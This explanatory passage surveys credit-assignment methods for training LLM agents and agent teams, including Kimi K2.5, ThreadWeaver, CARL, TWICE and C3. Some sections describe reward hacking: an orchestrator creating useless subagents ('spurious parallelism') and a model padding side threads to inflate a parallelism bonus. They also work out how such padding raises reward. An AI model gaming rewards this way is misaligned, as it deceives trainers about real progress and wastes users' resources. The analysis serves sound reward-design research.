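LAMaS chooses from a fixed list of operators, but the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, decides for itself how to divide a task and creates subagents to work on the parts. In the training described in the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), only the orchestrator learns, and the subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. The Kimi team chose this because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did good work. With fixed subagents, the team didn't have to divide credit among them, for instance by replacing one agent's work and measuring the difference.

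The reward for the orchestrator has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, scores the final result. The r_parallel term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. The team found that without it, an orchestrator tends to do everything itself, which they call serial collapse. The cause is similar to that of lazy optimization in kernels. Delegation helps only once the orchestrator can do it well, so early in training, working alone is the safer way to earn the outcome reward.

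Rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents led to gaming that the report calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. The reward r_finish, which depends on the proportion of subtasks that the subagents complete, is meant to prevent this. It discourages subtasks that no subagent can finish, but not ones that are easy and useless. For example, an orchestrator that asked ten subagents for the capital of France would receive both extra rewards in full.

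The team therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the outcome. The announcement on the Kimi website describes this as encouraging parallel work early on and gradually shifting the focus to success at the task. The orchestrator then gains no reward from creating useless subagents. It has also had practice at delegating by that point, which makes a return to serial collapse less likely. According to the report, parallelism and accuracy both rose gradually throughout training.

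The outcome reward alone would still not favour a fast swarm over a slow one. For that, the team limits each attempt by its critical steps instead of its total steps:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 20, 12 and 30 steps, and then one step to write the answer. The attempt uses 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 critical steps out of 64 total steps. Splitting the 30-step subtask into two parallel subtasks of 15 steps lowers the critical count to 22. Adding ten 5-step subagents to the original three leaves it at 32, so useless subagents neither help the orchestrator stay within the limit nor count against it. The measure also treats every step as equally long, whether it is a quick calculation or a slow download.

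The training tasks were chosen to fit this limit. Some require searching many independent sources and others require following several lines of reasoning, and a single agent would struggle to finish them in the steps it is allowed. The instructions never tell the model to work in parallel.

On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent. It scored 74.9% with context management, which clears accumulated material when it becomes too long, and 78.4% with the swarm. Most of the improvement is therefore available without a swarm. Part of the swarm's advantage may also come from how it handles long material, since each subagent reads its sources separately and the orchestrator receives only what the subagent returns. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many items, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%.

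The benefit in time is larger. In wide searches, the swarm matched a single agent's score with at most a third of the critical steps, and sometimes less than a quarter. These figures compare two ways of running the finished model, so they don't show how much the rewards for creating subagents and finishing subtasks contributed.

### A bonus for parallel reasoning

A single model can also divide its own reasoning. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to do this on mathematics problems. At any point the model can briefly outline several subproblems. Separate threads then work on them at the same time, without access to one another's work, and the model continues with all their results in its context. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned the format from 959 solutions that GPT-5 had rewritten and about 17,500 of its own.

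Time here means the number of tokens on the longest path, which consists of the sequential parts and the longest thread in each parallel block. Tokens are a good stand-in for actual time in this setting, as Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 between the two across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks.

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 plus a bonus, and a wrong answer earns nothing:

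bonus = min(0.5 × (1 − longest path / total tokens), 0.2)

If a solution has 20,000 tokens in total and a longest path of 15,000, the bonus is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The bonus reaches its maximum of 0.2 when 40% of the tokens are off the longest path.

Unlike LAMaS, ThreadWeaver applies GRPO's single advantage for the whole solution to every thread. Lian and colleagues prove that this gives the correct policy gradient, the direction in which training should change the model to raise the expected reward. In their proof, the probability of the whole solution is the product of its segments' probabilities, so the solution's reward multiplies each segment's contribution to the gradient equally. The same reasoning applies to the version of LAMaS that penalizes all operators equally, so its updates would be right on average, though noisy. The critical-path weights may reduce the noise, but the updates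 then no longer exactly follow the gradient of the expected time.

Lian and colleagues compared ThreadWeaver with the same model trained to reason sequentially. Across six mathematics benchmarks, ThreadWeaver averaged 71.9% accuracy and the sequential model 72.2%. The mean longest path fell from 15,100 tokens to 13,200. In a test on 50 problems, using four GPUs for the threads instead of one cut the average time from 162 to 142 seconds. The speedup was modest given the extra hardware, as one would expect when many reasoning steps depend on earlier ones.

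Only part of that gain comes from parallel work. On Minerva Math, where ThreadWeaver had its largest speedup, the sequential model wrote 10,600 tokens on average. ThreadWeaver wrote 8,400, of which 7,300 were on the longest path. Two thirds of the 3,300-token reduction in path length therefore came from writing less overall, and one third from writing in parallel.

### Larger bonuses from longer side threads

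The bonus compares the longest path with the model's own total, so the model can raise it by adding tokens outside that path. For example, if a solution has a longest path of 10,000 tokens and a total of 12,500, the bonus is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. If the model pads the shorter threads until the total reaches 16,667 tokens, the bonus doubles to 0.2. The user waits just as long but pays for 4,167 more tokens.

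The bonus can even be higher for a slow solution than for a fast one. A correct solution with 12,000 tokens on its longest path and 20,000 in total gets a bonus of 0.2, while one with 8,000 on its longest path and 9,000 in total gets 0.06.

Paying the bonus only for correct answers doesn't remove this incentive, because a padded solution can still be correct. The cap keeps the bonus small and limits how much padding is worthwhile, but the bonus can still offset lower accuracy. A model that answers 60% of problems correctly and always earns the full bonus gets an average reward of 0.60 × 1.2 = 0.72, the same as a model that answers 72% correctly and never earns a bonus.

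In their appendix on reward hacking, Lian and colleagues report no clear evidence that the model inflated its bonus with redundant branches. They credit the training on good examples, the small capped bonus and a limit of 40,000 tokens per solution. The limit would not prevent the padding in the example above, which uses far fewer tokens. They also describe a borderline case in which the model, asked how many zeros are at the end of 42!, started two threads that each did the main calculation and checked the method on smaller numbers. The answer was correct, so the duplicated work would have counted towards the bonus.

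An ablation offers stronger evidence that the bonus can favour worse behaviour. ThreadWeaver leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and adding it back lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.9% to 74.8%.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences in the bonus into large advantages. Suppose all eight rollouts for a problem are correct, four with a bonus of 0.10 and four with 0.12. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.01, and the standard deviation is also 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A group with four correct answers, four wrong answers and no bonuses gets the same advantages. The model then learns as much from a trivial difference in parallelism as from the difference between right and wrong. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.01 in the first group and ±0.5 in the second.

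The lengths of the solutions changed as well:

| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Total tokens | Longest path | Bonus for these lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With division by the standard deviation | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 | 0.19 |
| Without it | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 | 0.10 |

The last column is calculated from the average lengths rather than measured in the experiment. The model trained with the division was less accurate and took longer, yet a correct answer of its average length would earn nearly twice the bonus. It wrote 11,400 tokens off the longest path, compared with 4,200 for the other model. Lian and colleagues don't describe what those extra threads contained, so some may have been real attempts to solve the problem. But one would expect this pattern if training put too much weight on the bonus.

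They recommend judging speed by comparison with a sequential model, because the ratio of a solution's total tokens to its longest path can exaggerate the saving. On AIME 2025, ThreadWeaver's total was 1.18 times its longest path, but it was only 1.03 times as fast as the sequential model. Working in parallel had increased the total from 24,600 tokens to 27,300, because the model had to write outlines and the threads repeated some of each other's work.

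A trainer could also use that comparison in the reward, by measuring the sequential model's average length on each problem in advance and substituting it for the total. Padding the side threads would then not raise the bonus. On the AIME 2025 averages, the bonus would fall from 0.06 to 0.01, which reflects the actual saving much better. Such a bonus would also reward the model for writing less, as on Minerva Math, but that is fine if the aim is to reach a correct answer sooner.

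### Penalizing the longest path directly

Lian and colleagues considered penalizing the longest path to reduce padding, but worried that token counts are hard to balance against correctness and that the penalty might discourage long reasoning where a problem needs it. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added such a penalty and addressed the first concern by measuring each path's length in standard deviations from the mean.

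Their reward keeps ThreadWeaver's bonus and adds credit for the share of tokens in two kinds of branches. Subtask branches solve separate parts of a problem, and the answer needs all of them. Trial branches try different approaches to the same part, and most of them may fail. Zhang and colleagues classified the reasoning of nine models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Trials made up more than half of the steps that could run in parallel for every model, and 65.5% for DeepSeek-V4. The figures are less certain for models whose reasoning is hidden, because the classification relies on summaries.

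Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter base model as ThreadWeaver, with and without the penalty. The results below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks. The number after each branch reward is its weight in the formula.

| Training | Longest path (tokens) | Total divided by longest path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14,100 | 1.27 | 78.3% |
| Subtask reward 0.05, no penalty | 16,600 | 1.75 | 80.3% |
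| Subtask reward 0.05, with penalty | 13,200 | 1.60 | 78.0% |
| Trial reward 0.1, no penalty | 15,700 | 1.71 | 80.4% |
| Trial reward 0.1, with penalty | 14,500 | 1.72 | 80.3% |

The paper's headline speedup of about 1.7 is the ratio in the third column. It does not mean the model answers 1.7 times as fast as a sequential one, or 1.7 times as fast as it did before. With the subtask reward and no penalty, the ratio rose from 1.27 to 1.75 while the longest path grew by 18%. Multiplying the ratio by the longest path suggests the total number of tokens grew from roughly 18,000 to 29,000. In all six runs without the penalty, the longest path was 14,900 to 16,600 tokens, which is longer than after imitation alone.

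The extra tokens may still have been useful, because accuracy rose by one to two points in those runs. It's hard to tell whether the branch rewards caused this, because every reinforcement-learning run in the comparison used one. Ordinary training on correct answers could explain some or all of the gain.

The penalty shortened the longest path by 7% to 20% in every matched pair of runs. It also lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with the subtask reward in the table, but by almost nothing with the trial reward. No run with the penalty got the longest path below 13,200 tokens, which is 6% less than after imitation alone. The penalty therefore mainly undid the lengthening that came with the other rewards.

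Trial branches also waste time in a way that none of these rewards directly addresses. Parason waits for all the branches in a block and passes their contents on to the model, so a long failed attempt can determine the total time even if another branch found the answer early. If a program can check the answer, the system could stop the remaining branches as soon as one succeeds. The controller in LAMaS does something similar when it skips operators because the existing answers agree, but it can skip only operators that have not started.

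## Measuring a step's importance by trying it again

A trainer can use resampling to find out which steps determine whether an answer is right. The trainer returns the agent to an earlier state, samples several actions from the policy, continues each one to the end of the task and compares the rewards. The critical path shows only which steps determine how long the answer takes.

*CARL*, which a team at the National University of Singapore published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, has a good case for an example. A search agent had to name the spouse of the performer of "Hold On", a song by Rosanne Cash. It found a page stating that Cash and Rodney Crowell married in 1979, and it answered "Rodney Crowell". But that marriage ended in 1992, and Cash married John Leventhal in 1995. Suppose, as a worked example, that a trainer goes back to the moment before the answer and samples four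 actions with these invented results:

| Sampled action | Final reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Search for Cash's spouse | 1 | +0.25 |
| Search for a biography of Cash | 1 | +0.25 |
| Search for whether Cash and Crowell divorced | 1 | +0.25 |
| Answer "Rodney Crowell" | 0 | −0.75 |

The average reward is 0.75, and an action's credit is its own reward minus that average. The state's importance instead measures how much the reward varies with the action chosen there. *CARL* calls this criticality and defines it as the standard deviation of the reward over the sampled actions, which is 0.43 here.

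Once the agent has read about the second marriage, all four sampled actions would probably lead to the right answer, so the average reward would be 1, and the criticality and every credit would be 0. A state from which every action fails also has a criticality of 0. Training uses the credits, and criticality indicates which states are worth rerunning from to measure them.

### Resampling in mathematics

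Resampling is simplest when the agent uses no tools, because the state is little more than the text so far. In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues fed partial solutions to math problems back into the model and sampled nine continuations from each point. The average reward of the nine is the estimated value of that point, and a step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it. Most steps had a credit close to zero.

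The paper compares this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that trains a second network to predict the values. For most of training, that network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Resampling made each training iteration up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But the models needed far fewer iterations, so the larger one reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in about a third.

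Nine continuations still give a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 50%, each value has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two values has a standard error of 0.24, which is larger than the effect of most steps. These errors partly cancel over many rollouts. Going from one continuation to three and then nine raised accuracy and shortened training overall.

This saves time compared with PPO, which has to train a second network. GRPO has no such network, and Singh and colleagues found that a reward based on sampled continuations did worse than GRPO on the same token budget. That makes it important to resample only a few well-chosen steps.

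### How many choices matter

*CARL* measured criticality in agents that answer questions with a search engine and a browser. It resampled the action at each of 294 states from 70 tasks. After that action, the agent always chose the most likely next token, so only the resampled action was random.

At more than half of the states, the choice had almost no effect on the reward. At about 10% of them, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4, which for a reward of 0 or 1 means the less common result occurs more than 20% of the time. Choosing search terms and web pages tended to matter more than reading or answering, and the first few choices more than later ones. The tasks had only about four states each, so the proportions may differ for an agent that takes a hundred steps.

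### Branching where the model is unsure

Measuring criticality at every state would cost too much during training, so CARL estimates it from the model's uncertainty. For a state s, it samples N actions and computes

H(s) = average over the N actions of −log(probability of the action) / number of tokens

This is the action entropy. It is about 0.1 if the model gives each token it writes a probability of 0.9, and about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. Training on a question then works as follows:

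1. The agent makes either one or eight complete attempts.
2. The program picks the state with the highest entropy per action already sampled there. It samples another action at that state and continues to the end.
3. It repeats step 2 until it has 16 such branches.
4. It works backwards from the rewards. A state's value is the average value of the states that its sampled actions led to, and an action's credit is again the change in value.
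5. The model learns only from actions at states where the program sampled at least two. It skips all other steps.

Averaging over actions in step 4 keeps the amount of exploration from distorting the values. Suppose the one attempt that begins with action A succeeded and all four that begin with action B failed. Averaging the two actions gives a value of 0.5, whereas averaging the five attempts, as an earlier method called TreeRL does, gives 0.2.

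By the paper's count, 16 branches provide between 17 and 32 actions to learn from, with the maximum when every branch starts at a new state. The average in the main experiments was 32.0, so nearly every branching point must have had exactly two actions. Each action's credit is then half the difference between the two actions' values, and each value may come from a single attempt.

### What each part of CARL contributes

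*CARL* scores answers by F1, which here measures the overlap between the words in the agent's answer and the reference answer. With a 4-billion-parameter model that could take up to 32 actions, CARL reached an average F1 of 59.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.4 for GRPO. It updated the model on 72% fewer actions per question than GRPO did (32.0 instead of 115.2).

CARL also had to generate 141.3 actions per question, 23% more than GRPO, so its total computation didn't fall by 72%. The team reports computing time for the version limited to 10 actions, in which CARL took 404 GPU-hours and GRPO took 423. A variant of CARL that begins with one complete attempt instead of eight took 253 GPU-hours and scored slightly higher than GRPO, at 57.6 against 57.0.

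The ablations also use the 10-action limit:

| Training | F1 | Difference from full CARL |
|---|---|---|
| Full CARL | 58.4 | |
| Updates on all steps | 57.5 | −0.9 |
| Branches at random states | 56.2 | −2.2 |
| Outcome reward instead of action-level credit | 52.9 | −5.5 |
| GRPO | 57.0 | −1.4 |

Action-level credit therefore contributes far more than skipping steps does. Its value is probably less than 5.5 points, though, because the variant without it scored 4.1 points below plain GRPO. That variant counts an action in the update once for every attempt that includes it, so the model may learn from the same early action several times with conflicting rewards. Random branching also scored below GRPO, which suggests that action-level credit helps only when it is measured at well-chosen states.

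The full method leads by a modest 1.4 points. This lead is statistically significant across four evaluations with different random seeds, but those evaluations don't measure how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training.

### Confident mistakes

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, which is only moderately related to how much a choice matters. In the study of 294 states, Cliff's delta between the entropies of high-criticality and low-criticality states was 0.42. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random high-criticality state has higher entropy than a random low-criticality state, minus the probability that it has lower entropy. If there are no ties, a value of 0.42 means that the high-criticality state has the higher entropy in 71% of such pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

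One reason for the errors may be that entropy also measures uncertainty about wording. Suppose the model writes a 50-token action in which one token decides which person it searches for. If two options for that token are equally likely and every other token is certain, the average entropy is 0.69/50, or 0.014. If the model is instead split evenly between two synonyms at each of ten tokens, the average is ten times as high, although none of those choices matters.

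A confident mistake is a more serious problem. If the policy answers "Rodney Crowell" 99% of the time and searches again 1% of the time, the entropy is low and the program probably won't branch there. The rule in step 5 then excludes the wrong answer from training, whereas GRPO would penalize it whenever another rollout in the group succeeded. *CARL* acknowledges that its method is less effective than GRPO in such cases, and recommends first teaching weak models basic competence by imitation.

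Measuring criticality directly wouldn't solve this, because criticality depends on how much results vary under the current policy rather than how much they could improve. If 1% of the sampled actions lead to a reward of 1 and the rest to 0, the standard deviation is only 0.10, so the state counts as unimportant even though a different action would correct the answer.

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead have the model identify the first faulty step in a failed attempt. The trainer returns to the point just before that step, samples several continuations and updates the model only on the new text. Because this method starts from a known failure, it can catch mistakes the model made confidently. It beat both GRPO and returning to random steps across ten reasoning benchmarks, and it learned two to three times as fast as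 either on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

The method depends on a correct diagnosis. Continuations that started before any error succeeded nearly twice as often as those that started after one. Samanta and colleagues also prove that, if the policy reaches states with room for improvement a fraction p of the time, a perfect diagnosis that returned only to those states would reduce the number of samples in their bound by a factor of 1/p². For p = 0.1, that is 100 times fewer samples.

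### Restoring a coding agent's environment

Resampling is harder when the agent edits files, because the trainer must also restore the files. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that a program can save and restore. For each rollout, the program selects up to four steps by multiplying entropy by a weight for the type of action, which is highest for file edits and lowest for reading. Combining the two worked better than using either entropy or action type alone.

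At each selected step, the program restores the sandbox, samples a different action and lets the agent continue to the end. The original action's credit is the original result minus the new one, which can only be +1, 0 or −1 because a task either passes or fails.

With a 14-billion-parameter model and the same number of rollouts, the method needed 321 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 processors, compared with 188 for GRPO. Given equal time on the same machine, the method collected fewer rollouts than GRPO (24,000 versus 37,824) but fixed more of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified (41.7% versus 36.7%), so resampling was worth the extra computing. The contrast with Singh and colleagues' result may come partly from using only four reruns in attempts of up to 50 steps.

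The benefit depends on a program being able to restore the environment with little overhead. In shorter runs with one random seed, the method scored 2.8 points higher than GRPO. Doubling the overhead of saving, restoring and rerunning halved that gain, and quadrupling the overhead eliminated it.

The reruns can also provide better attempts to learn from. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the original rollout with a rerun whenever the rerun did better, then applying ordinary GRPO. With equal computing time, this version fixed 34.4% of the bugs, compared with 36.2% when the reruns were used to assign credit and 33.3% for GRPO without reruns.

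Comparing an action with a bad alternative can mislead. Of 20,000 logged reruns, 12% began with an invalid action, and doing better than an invalid action is little evidence that the original was good. However, filtering out the invalid actions barely changed the score, from 36.2% to 36.4%.

Results may also differ for reasons unrelated to the action. Zhang recommends measuring how much results vary between reruns that should be identical, since a difference between two actions that is smaller than that variation isn't evidence that one is better. Li and colleagues trained only on tasks that behaved consistently in three test runs. This removes most randomness in the environment, but the model still samples its later actions at random.

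### Holding luck constant

Suppose action A leads to success 55% of the time and action B 45% of the time. If a trainer finishes the task once after each action, A succeeds and B fails in about 30% of comparisons (0.55 × 0.55). The reverse happens in about 20% (0.45 × 0.45), and the other 50% are ties. It takes about 130 comparisons to have a 95% chance that A has the higher average success rate. Halving the difference in success rates roughly quadruples that number.

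Much of this noise comes from choices that the agent makes after A or B. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) reduce it in *Same Luck, Different Choice* by using the same random numbers for those choices in both attempts. They call the second attempt a twin. If the luck were shared perfectly in the example above, A would succeed and B fail in 10% of comparisons, and B would never succeed when A failed. The average difference would still be 0.10, but 29 comparisons would give a 95% chance that at least one favours A.

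Their system, TWICE, relies on a way of sampling in which a program adds a random number to the score of every possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. If the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. The search tool and the answer checker always return the same output for the same input, so the random numbers and the agent's decisions determine the whole attempt. To measure a decision, TWICE does the following:

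1. It records the random numbers of the original attempt by turn, line and position within the line.
2. It returns to the decision and samples an alternative with new random numbers.
3. It continues the twin with the original random numbers for all later turns.
4. It subtracts the twin's reward from the original reward.

The labels in step 1 keep the two attempts aligned even if the alternative is longer. With one continuous sequence of random numbers, one extra word would shift all the random numbers used after it.

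One training question asked whether Arthur's Magazine or First for Women started publication first. The agent first searched for when Arthur's Magazine was first published, while the twin searched for both magazines together. Both reached the right answer, so the agent's query got a credit of 0. A rerun with independent randomness had stopped early and failed, which gave the same query an undeserved +1. The agent's second search, for the launch year of First for Women, got a deserved +1 because its twin answered immediately and was wrong.

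Sharing the random numbers doesn't bias the credit, because each attempt on its own is still an ordinary sample from the policy. Only the variance changes:

variance with shared luck = (1 − ρ) × variance with independent luck

Here ρ measures how closely the two results move together. It averaged 0.57 in the experiments, so twins removed 57% of the variance. ρ was 0.72 for decisions that hardly matter but 0.21 for the most important ones, because a decision that changes what the agent reads also changes everything it writes afterwards.

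TWICE also chooses where to run twins. It tests a decision with a probability proportional to the square root of the predicted chance that the results will differ, divided by the resources needed to run the twin. It then divides the measured credit by that probability, so that rarely tested decisions still count fully on average. A small model predicts the chance of different results from nine inputs, including entropy, and learns from earlier twins. It ranks a random pair of decisions correctly 79% of the time, compared with 71% for entropy in *CARL*, although the tasks and the definitions of importance differ.

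### How much shared luck helps

Surio and colleagues added the twin credit to GRPO's usual advantage and trained search agents on two sizes of model. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, averaged over seven benchmarks:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model | Tokens generated relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 42.0 | 1.0 |
| GRPO with twice the rollouts | 38.1 | 42.7 | 2.0 |
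| Counterfactual Rollout Replay | 40.3 | 44.3 | 1.7 |
| VinePPO, two continuations per point | 40.8 | 44.8 | 3.2 |
| TWICE | 42.7 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

TWICE generated 68% fewer extra tokens than VinePPO. It also beat GRPO even when GRPO had twice the rollouts, so the gain doesn't come just from more computation. When the twins had independent luck and everything else stayed the same, the 3B model still scored 41.2. Resampling and choosing where to do it therefore account for 3.8 of the 5.3 points gained over GRPO, and shared luck accounts for the other 1.5.

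To check the credits, the team estimated the effect of 1,036 decisions, using 128 extra rollouts for each. Among decisions with an estimated effect of at least 0.05, GRPO's credit had the wrong sign in 31.8% of cases, compared with 21.7% for Counterfactual Rollout Replay, 18.6% for VinePPO and 6.9% for TWICE.

This comparison favours TWICE because a tie doesn't count as a wrong sign, and 71% of its training twins ended in ties. Surio and colleagues also ran a simulation where they could calculate the true effects exactly, and there they broke ties at random. A single twin got the sign right 56% of the time and an independent rerun 57%. With 16 comparisons per decision, twins were right 89% of the time and reruns 76%. The original comparison also relies on noisy estimates of the true effects, with a standard error of up to 0.09, so some decisions above the 0.05 threshold may not have mattered.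 Methods that rarely tie would get many of those wrong by chance.

Ties are still useful in training, since a decision with no measured effect adds nothing to the update, while credit with the wrong sign makes the policy worse. Agents trained with TWICE answered before finding all the evidence, as in the Rosanne Cash example, 8.8 times per 100 multi-step questions, compared with 19.0 for GRPO. In a separate experiment with a small penalty for each search, TWICE cut the average number of searches from 2.41 to 1.92 and answered more accurately than GRPO. A twin that answers immediately and is still right shows that a search was unnecessary.

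Shared luck works best when a program can replay the tools exactly. Surio and colleagues tested this by replacing each retrieved passage with another one 30% of the time. The correlation between twins fell from 0.57 to 0.36, but TWICE still scored 1.7 points above Counterfactual Rollout Replay. On a live website, the program would need a stored copy of each page so that both attempts read the same text. Longer tasks also weaken the correlation, because small differences accumulate. It fell to 0.50 when agents were allowed eight searches instead of four, and the team has not yet tested agents that make dozens of searches.

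## Measuring what a message, agent or plan choice contributed by replacing it

In a team of agents, a trainer can resample one agent's actions in the same way, but can also replace something larger, such as a message, a whole agent, or one choice in the plan that organized the team. The credit each of these receives then depends on what the trainer replaces it with.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied this problem around 2000, long before language models worked in teams. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, each agent's reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have got with that agent's action fixed at a default. Researchers now call this a difference reward:

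Dᵢ = R(everyone's actions) − R(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by a default)

The default can be a fixed action or no action. The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so an action that raises Dᵢ by 0.1 also raises the team's reward by 0.1. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other agents' actions.

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested this in a simulation where agents repeatedly choose a night of the week to visit a bar that gets worse when crowded. When every agent received the team's reward, the group took 1,250 weeks to settle on the best arrangement if only one night counted, and 6,500 weeks if all nights counted equally. With difference rewards, the group did so about 5 times as fast in the first case and more than 30 times as fast in the second.

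### The choice of default

Suppose a team succeeds 60% of the time after reading an agent's plan, but would succeed 50% of the time with no plan and 70% of the time with the kind of plan the agent usually writes. The plan gets a credit of +0.10 compared with no plan and −0.10 compared with the usual plan. The second credit is the better training signal because the agent usually writes better plans. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls a comparison with the agent's average action the Aristocrat utility. Under mild approximations, using the average action as the replacement makes the effect of an agent's own action easiest to distinguish from the effects of everyone else's.

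COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, uses a learned version of this comparison. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trained a critic, a network that predicts the team's reward Q for any combination of actions. The advantage of agent i's action is

Aᵢ = Q(actual actions) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(actual actions, with agent i's replaced by a′)

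The sum runs over every action a′ the agent could take, with each weighted by its probability under the agent's policy πᵢ. If a soldier in a game attacks 80% of the time and retreats 20% of the time, and the critic predicts rewards of 0.7 and 0.2, the baseline is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. Subtracting the baseline from each prediction gives +0.10 for attacking and −0.40 for retreating. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, this baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so it doesn't bias training. In StarCraft battles, COMA learned faster and played better than other multi-agent methods with critics.

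A language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages for a program to list, so a trainer has to sample a few alternatives. The credit is also only as accurate as the critic's predictions.

### Two agents with the same answer

Difference rewards work badly when agents duplicate each other's efforts. Suppose two agents each find the correct answer, and the team gets a reward of 1 if at least one of them does. Removing either agent changes nothing, so each gets zero credit, although removing both would lose the reward. If each agent instead finds half of what the answer needs, removing either one loses the whole reward, so each gets a credit of 1 and the credits add up to 2 for a reward of 1.

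The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always divides the exact total. It adds the agents to the team one at a time, records how much each one raises the reward on joining, and averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [R(agents before i, and i) − R(agents before i)]

When both agents have the same answer, whichever joins first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages one half. When each has half the answer, whichever joins second gets 1, so each again averages one half. The division is fair, but it gives the same result for a team that could lose either agent and a team that needs both. Measuring the effect of removing each agent is more useful for deciding whether to drop one, as long as the trainer measures the others again after dropping it.

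Computing exact Shapley values requires measuring the reward for every subset of the team. There are 4 subsets with two agents, 1,024 with ten, and more than a million with twenty, and each may need several runs because results vary. Sampling only some of the orders in which agents could join the team reduces the work but makes the values noisier. SHARP, the system in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), uses Shapley values to credit the agents in a language-model team, one of which searches the web for the others.

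### Restarting a conversation at any message

When agents cooperate by exchanging text, a trainer can often test an alternative by running it instead of predicting its result. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) work out when such a rerun is exact in *The Trace Is the State*. In the teams they study, a program builds each agent's input from the task, earlier messages and a fixed template. Apart from random sampling, nothing else influences what the agent writes. The text record is therefore the complete state of the team, so a program can cut it off before any message, insert a different one, and let the later agents continue.

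Teams that use tools can meet this condition if the record also includes what the tools returned, what the agents had in memory, and who acted next. As with a single agent, the condition fails if the program can neither restore nor resample something that affects later steps.

The C3 method applies resampling to whole messages. It samples several alternative messages from the same agent, lets the later agents finish the task one or more times from each one, and credits each message with its average reward minus the average reward of the others.

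During training, a Reasoner writes two plans for a problem and an Actor writes four solutions for each plan. The method scores each plan by subtracting the other plan's success rate from its own. If three solutions for plan A are correct but only one for plan B is, plan A gets 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and plan B gets −0.5. The method compares each solution only with the other three for the same plan. A correct solution for plan A therefore gets 1 − 2/3 = +0.33, while the one correct solution for plan B gets +1 because the other three failed. This takes 10 messages, whereas eight independent attempts, each with its own plan, would take 16.

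To check the credits, the researchers ranked four alternative messages at each of 79 decision points and compared the rankings with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations per message. C3 used four continuations per message, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 came close to the highest agreement one could expect. A critic trained on rollouts from 400 other decision points reached only 0.29, and it still fell short of C3 with four times as much data. The critic was a small text encoder, so a larger one might do better. Critics also have the advantage of needing no reruns once trained.

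### When reruns are exact but too noisy

C3's credit is unbiased, but it can be too noisy to use. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the messages alike. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 for the first message in a two-agent team, 0.15 in a chain of five agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten.

The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and later agents can often make up for a poor restatement, so the true values of alternative first messages differ very little. Their variance was 0.003, compared with 0.077 in the two-agent team, while the noise roughly doubled. From these figures, each half would need roughly 100 continuations per message, instead of two, to be as reliable as in the two-agent team. The experiment tested only the first message, and later messages in a long chain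 may be easier to measure.

With messages limited to 512 tokens, the two-agent team scored 82.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, after training with C3. It scored 74.5% with MAGRPO, which gives every message in an attempt the same credit, and 69.3% with MAPPO, which uses a critic. All three methods used eight rollouts per problem, and each score is an average over five training runs.

The advantage was much smaller with a limit of 2,048 tokens, where the team scored 88.5% before training, 89.5% after C3 and 88.9% after MAPPO. Much of the gain under the tighter limit may therefore come from learning to write solutions that fit. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 63.0% to 65.3% with C3 and to 64.2% with MAPPO, with one training run each. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because it regenerates only the messages after the one it replaces.

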